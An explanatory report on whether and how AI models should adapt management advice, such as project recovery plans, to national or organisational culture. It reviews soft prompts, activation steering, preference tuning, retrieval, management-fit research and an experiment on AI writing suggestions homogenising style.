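The table shows the average errors for four small open models. The middle method adds two sentences about the country to the prompt. For China, one of them is about respect for elders and authority.

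| | Hofstede: country named | Hofstede: soft prompt | World Values Survey: country named | World Values Survey: two sentences | World Values Survey: soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 24.6 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| United States | 20.7 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| China | 27.4 | 13.9 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| India | 16.1 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

India's Hofstede averages leave out Llama 3.1 8B, because its published figures are identical to China's and look like a copying error.

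The large improvement on Hofstede's scores mostly shows that the search works, since those scores were its target. The World Values Survey is a fairer test, and there the soft prompts clearly did better than naming the country. But two ordinary sentences did better than the soft prompts for Saudi Arabia and about as well for China, and they didn't require the search, which took an average of 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

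Some of the gain may again come from more usable answers. When the researchers couldn't interpret an answer, they counted it as neutral. If every answer is neutral, the differences in Hofstede's formula are all zero, and any model gets the same error. With the two sentences about China, three different models had an error of exactly 26.24, possibly because all their answers were counted as neutral.

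#### What happened in free text

The researchers also used three AI judges to compare free-text and multiple-choice answers. For most combinations of model and country, the judges preferred the answers written with soft prompts. But among the search settings tried for China, the one with the lowest error on Hofstede's questionnaire scored 10 out of 100 with the judges, while two with larger errors scored 80. A model can therefore match the survey closely and still write answers that the judges consider a poor fit for the country.

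The published samples show how this can go wrong. When asked who it was, the model with the Saudi prompt said it was a devout Muslim born in Mecca and a descendant of the Prophet Muhammad. The model with the Indian prompt called itself individualistic or collectivistic depending on which option came first, so it may simply have been picking option 1. On a cultural knowledge quiz, Mistral's accuracy for Saudi Arabia fell from 65% to 47%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy for China fell from 63% to 49%. However, the smallest model improved for every country.

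A firm could use the same search with a different target, such as its own employees' answers about who makes decisions. The firm would need a model it can run itself, because ordinary chat services accept only text. Someone would still have to check the resulting plans.

### Steering and preference tuning

Activation steering changes the model's calculations while it writes. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to do this for cultural values. At each layer of the model, the text becomes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers pair a dilemma with two options from opposite ends of a cultural dimension and record the activations for each. The typical difference between them, over many dilemmas, gives a steering vector v. They then add the vector to the activations h at a chosen layer:

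new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. In a dilemma about a late project, one option could let the team choose what to drop and the other could leave the choice to the director. The dilemmas mention no country, which avoids one obvious source of stereotypes. But if the team options also involved less paperwork, the vector would probably remove sign-offs as well as move decisions to the team. Anyone using it on plans would have to vary who decides and the amount of paperwork separately.

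*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares another method with steering by country. The researchers suggest that one fixed direction is poorly suited to their target, which has six attributes. A single direction might suit a recovery plan just as badly. *VIAS* (2026) addresses the problem of several values at once and is one of the few proposals meant for organisations.

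Most preference tuning pools the judgements of many people, but it can also target particular values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses pairs of full, advice-style answers, only one of which strongly expresses a given value. This format is much closer to a manager's request than a survey question is, though the values are personal rather than rules for running a team.

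Raters from several countries could supply such pairs for work advice. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Jinnai which suggests that the content of the judgements matters more than their language. A model tuned on English data that reflected Japanese moral norms did better than one tuned on Japanese data that reflected Western norms. But recruiting more varied raters isn't enough if the developer pools their votes, because tuning can amplify the preferences of a small majority. The developer would need to train separate models or tell the model whose preferences apply.

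### Handbooks and past plans

A firm's own documents are a better guide to its habits than a national average. The firm can use them with a model through retrieval, in which software finds passages that resemble the request and adds them to the prompt, or through fine-tuning, in which the firm trains the model on the documents beforehand.

The cultural studies offer only indirect evidence about either approach, because they used encyclopedia articles and survey answers instead of company documents. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Wikipedia information about each culture, its scores on the labelling tests hardly changed. Xu and colleagues had more success with material closer to the task. For each test question, they added the five most similar survey questions to the prompt, with the target country's real answers. This method, combined with naming the country, scored 67.3 on average,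 the same as fine-tuning. The score rose by about seven points for Thailand and six for India, but fell by five for the United States and Australia.

By analogy, a few past recovery plans should help a model more than a page about company values. But past plans also contain old practices. If a steering committee approved the last five plans, the model will probably include committee approval in the sixth, even if the firm has since abolished the committee. Retrieval can also miss exceptions to a company's general rule, such as the GitLab team whose decision owners explain their decisions in writing. A system that found only the general rule would give that team the wrong procedure.

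Experiments by Adilazuarda and colleagues show a further risk of fine-tuning on documents. The table gives the chat models' scores out of 100 on a general-knowledge test after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions and answers | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia articles | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| Both | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |

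Gemma probably kept most of what it knew. The researchers think training on articles alone made the models worse at following instructions, and adding questions and answers largely prevented this. A handbook is more like an encyclopedia article than a set of questions and answers, so a firm that trains a model on its handbook should probably mix in examples of requests and good replies.

None of the tests of CultureLLM, CulturePark, CultureSPA and the soft prompts used project plans or methods documents. A firm could run a more relevant test by taking ten of its finished projects, withholding their plans, and having a model write new ones with and without access to the remaining documents. Staff who don't know which version they are reading would mark every line that puts a decision, an approval or an objection in the wrong place. The test should include a rule that changed recently. With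 retrieval, the firm can update that rule by replacing a page, but a fine-tuned model may keep following the old rule until someone retrains it.

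## When a mismatch does harm and when adapting does

A recovery plan that clashes with an office's habits may fail there, or it may work better than anything the office would have done by itself. Management researchers were debating this long before AI models gave such advice. Supporters of "best fit" expect practices to work better when they match the local culture, while supporters of "best practice" expect good practices to work almost everywhere. A model that favours egalitarian advice will do harm in firms with steep hierarchies if best fit is right, but could do them good if best practice is right.

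### Whether matching the local culture pays

In a passage that Gerhart quotes, Hofstede advises multinationals to fit their management practices to the local culture "for best results". *Culture and Congruence* (Newman and Nollen, 1996), one of the first tests of this idea, compared the European and Asian work units of a single multinational. It paired each of the five cultural dimensions Hofstede used at the time with a similar management practice. Units did better financially when their practices matched the national culture.

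Comparing units of one company removes many of the differences between firms, but makes the result harder to apply to other companies. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because head office may impose its own methods on units that are already losing money, which would produce the same pattern even if poor fit did no damage.

People's reactions to being left out of a decision seem to vary between countries. In three studies by Brockner and colleagues (2001), having little say lowered people's commitment to their organisation more in the United States and Germany than in China, Mexico and Hong Kong. A plan that leaves everything to a steering committee might therefore reduce goodwill more in an American team than in a Chinese one. But this is a difference of degree, and it doesn't mean that people in China prefer to have no say.

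The largest body of evidence favours best practice. Wisconsin School of Business' *Do High Performance Human Resource Work Systems Work Equally Well* (2014) describes a meta-analysis by Tanja Rabl, Gerhart and two colleagues, who pooled 156 results from 35,767 firms and workplaces in 29 countries. They studied sets of practices such as selective hiring, training, performance pay and employee participation in decisions. Firms that used these sets more did better, with a correlation that averaged 0.28 and was positive in every country. Rabl and colleagues had expected a weaker link in countries with high power distance and strong collectivism, but found a stronger one. Fit with the national culture helped only in "tight" cultures, where norms are strict and people tolerate little deviation, and it helped only slightly there.

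A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the differences in performance, and it may partly reflect that successful firms can better afford training. Participation was only one part of these sets, so the average can't show whether it works everywhere on its own.

For *High-Performance Work Systems and Organizational Performance Across Societal Cultures*, Dastmalchian, Bacon and colleagues (2020) surveyed 387 organisations and 7,187 employees in 14 countries and analysed each group of practices separately. The second column of the table shows the estimated link between each group and financial performance. The third shows how much that link changes when a country's power distance is one standard deviation higher.

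| Practices | Link with financial performance | Change with higher power distance |
|---|---|---|
| Skills (selective hiring, training) | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Motivation (internal promotion, appraisals) | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Participation (work teams, shared decisions) | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| All combined | 0.56 | −0.66 |

Only the change for participation is statistically significant. It is large enough to turn a small gain into a small loss in countries with high power distance, and the results for labour productivity were similar. This supports the worry about egalitarian advice, because the team-meeting plan recommends shared decisions.

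The study by Dastmalchian and colleagues doesn't establish whether culture limits the benefits of the practices combined, although they conclude that it doesn't. At face value, their estimated change of −0.66 would cancel the whole gain of 0.56. The estimate wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11), partly because 14 countries are too few to measure such an effect precisely.

They still advise firms in high-power-distance countries to use participation, but only together with training and suitable rewards. Their explanation, which they had no data to test, is that staff learn little from an isolated practice about what their leaders want, so they fall back on the habits of the wider culture. If this is right, a recovery plan is riskier than a full management system, because it may have staff share in one decision in a firm where nothing else has changed.

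A manager's behaviour may matter more than the match with staff values. Rao and Pearce (2016), in *Should Management Practice Adapt to Cultural Values?*, studied teams on outsourced IT projects at a large non-Western multinational. They measured how far employees accepted differences of rank in society and, separately, how far supervisors reinforced those differences at work. They compared 993 ethnically Indian employees in India and the United States. Employees whose supervisors did little to reinforce rank reported more open communication and more new ideas, whatever their own views on rank. Trust between colleagues helped to explain the link.

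So an employee can accept rank and still work better for a boss who doesn't insist on it. But the same employees described both the supervisor and the team, and someone who likes the boss may rate both favourably. Rao and Pearce also report better "future performance", but they measured this with opinions about the client and the market, such as whether "this client is trustworthy". They also had senior managers rate current performance, but their summary of the results mentions no gain there.

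A firm's own culture may matter more than national culture or the fit between the two. In a study of manufacturing by Naor and colleagues, organisational culture affected performance more than either did. For a recovery plan, this is another reason to ask how the firm works before asking where it is based.

### What AI suggestions did to people's writing

None of that research involved AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on four subjects: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 of them as they typed, and they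 could accept or ignore the suggestions. The other 53 wrote without help.

The researchers then measured how similar the Indian and American texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also trained a simple classifier to predict each writer's country from the text.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Country guessed correctly, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
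| Country guessed correctly, email only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The email result is the most relevant to work. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 55% of the time, so the classifier could barely tell the countries apart when people had AI suggestions. With so few emails, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it can't come from people replacing Indian dishes with pizza, because an email about leave gives little reason to mention such things. The researchers also checked whether the AI had simply corrected Indian writers' grammar, and found that errors fell by about the same amount in both groups.

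Suggestions made Indian texts more like unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts more like unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects were small. American texts also became more like each other. The most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", so both groups may partly have been moving towards GPT-4o's stock email, which happens to be closer to how Americans write.

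Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. AI cut Indian writers' time by 35% and Americans' by 30%, which isn't a significant difference, yet Agarwal and colleagues write that Americans had greater efficiency gains. They base this on typing speed per accepted suggestion, which tends to be lower for anyone who accepts many. They also report that Indian writers edited suggestions in significantly more tasks (63.5%, against 59.4% for Americans), but their test drew 100 random resamples of each country's tasks and treated every resample as new data. With the 260 tasks people actually completed, a four-point gap is well within chance.

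The experiment shows that a model's habits can enter a message without the writer asking for advice. But nobody sent these emails, so it can't show whether the new style would have bothered an Indian boss or done any damage.

Managers seem to want help that fits their workplace. For *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication*, Wilhelm, Ding and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 managers about a system in which GPT-4 plays an employee in a difficult conversation while a second AI agent coaches the manager. The managers wanted feedback that took account of their situation, and more control over the simulated employees. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that making those employees realistic can make them biased. The findings are opinions about a training tool, and the researchers didn't follow the managers back to their teams. Neither study measured whether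 an AI's output affected a project's schedule or budget.

### The case for adapting

The first reason to adapt is trust. Some researchers cited by Rao and Pearce argue that where power distance is high, a manager who asks staff to decide can look incompetent or seem to be avoiding the job. If a manager there does this on a model's advice, the team might spend the Monday meeting waiting to hear what the manager wants, and lose another day. The manager may then trust the model less, even on subjects where its advice is good.

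Advice that fits the firm is also easier to use, because the manager doesn't have to translate "the team decides" into whatever the firm does. When advice doesn't fit, a manager in a hurry may not translate it at all. In the writing experiment, 53% of the Indian writers' text came from the AI, compared with 42% of the Americans'. If the same happened with plans, the people furthest from a model's default would also rely on it most.

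AI advice could also spread a single management style. Models from every developer chose the Nordic answers most often in CCD-Bench, and if that preference carries over to real plans, firms on every continent will get similar advice. Gerhart describes a theory that a firm's culture can be a lasting advantage because rivals find it hard to copy. Under that theory, a firm would lose part of its advantage by running its projects the way everyone else does.

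This last argument supports adapting advice to the organisation and works against adapting it to the country. If a model gave every firm in Japan the same "Japanese" plan, advice would vary more between countries but no more within them. Gerhart points out that firms choose their staff and staff choose their firms, so an unusual company may be full of people who like how it works, and a plan based on the national average would suit them badly.

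### The case against adapting

A manager's country is a poor guide to that manager's own attitude to hierarchy. *The Moderating Effects of Power Distance on the Budgetary Participation-Performance Relationship* covers managers from Mexico, Korea and China, all countries with high power distance scores. Most of these managers scored in the lower half of the scale. Those who took part in setting budgets tended to perform better, whether their own scores were high or low. A model that advised against participation because of the managers' country would have been wrong about most of them.

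Country scores also depend on when and whom researchers ask. When Dastmalchian and colleagues measured power distance again with GLOBE's questions, their country scores correlated at 0.60 with GLOBE's older ones, compared with more than 0.8 for two kinds of collectivism. Models can add their own errors, and some have greatly exaggerated Japan's power distance.

Even an accurate description of local norms doesn't show who supports them. People in GLOBE's Confucian Asia cluster want much less power distance than they have. A manager who asks a model for a plan and the staff who must carry it out may want different amounts of power distance, but only the manager is talking to the model. Adapting to "how things are done here" favours one side of that disagreement, usually the people who already make the decisions.

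The most serious risk is that deference stops bad news from reaching anyone who can act on it. Rao and Pearce summarise earlier work in which Jone Pearce found that employees under autocratic bosses in communist Hungary and Lithuania trusted neither their bosses nor their colleagues, and reported withholding information instead of cooperating. These bosses behaved in ways the local culture accepted, so advice designed to fit that culture would not have addressed the problem. Life under a communist state also gave people other reasons to keep quiet. The information they withheld wasn't necessarily about danger or fraud, but an engineer who has learned to hide delays from a boss could use the same methods to hide a failed safety test.

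A model can adapt its advice on how to deliver a warning to the local culture while ensuring that the warning still reaches someone who can act on it. In a firm with strict ranks, the engineer could report the failed test to the section head privately and in writing. The plan also needs a second person who can receive the warning, such as a safety officer, in case the section head doesn't act on it. Removing that second route because it seems disrespectful in that culture would be dangerous. Reports of misconduct also need a second route, because the person next up the chain may be the one responsible.

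### Stating the assumption

A model could instead write the plan, state what it has assumed, and offer an alternative with its cost. For the late project, this might take three sentences:

> This plan assumes that your team can drop features without anyone's approval. If your department head must approve, you can send the list on Monday and allow two days for a reply. That is slower, but the head is less likely to reverse the decision later.

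This avoids guessing from the country's name. It also lets the manager correct the model, which is quicker than describing the whole organisation beforehand.

When a manager with a late project asks for a plan, a model that offers three hands back part of the work. This is a good reason to avoid long lists of options, but a weak reason to leave out a short note under a single plan. Asking for one answer doesn't remove the assumption behind it either. In Wang and Suresh's test, models that had to give a single answer in English mostly defaulted to American rules.

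The preference for a single answer may vary too. In research described by MIT Sloan, Lu and colleagues count giving a range instead of one definitive answer as a sign of holistic thinking, which was more common in the models' Chinese answers than in their English ones. This finding is about models, not what Chinese managers want to read, so it is only a reason to check before assuming that everyone prefers a single answer.

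A harder problem is whether models would state the right assumptions. In CCD-Bench, 87.9% of the models' explanations mentioned at least two cultural dimensions, but Rahman and Salam call this pluralism shallow. A model can write that a plan "balances teamwork with performance" without mentioning that it takes a decision away from somebody. It can also disclose a harmless assumption, such as a team size of seven, and leave out that nobody has a chance to object. A useful note has to name the person who decides and state how much time, money or goodwill the alternative would use up.

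A note about an assumption is worth the reader's time when a wrong guess would do harm or be hard to reverse, for example when the plan has the team tell a client about a delay before the director knows. If the plan puts the task list on a shared board, no note is needed, because a team that prefers a spreadsheet will use one anyway.

A ten-word autocomplete suggestion has no room to state its assumptions. Writers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took no more than half a second to dismiss over two-thirds of the suggestions they rejected, so they would probably not have compared alternatives either. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that people using such built-in tools can't prompt the model to suit their own culture. The developer therefore chooses the style, or an employer does if the developer provides a setting for it.
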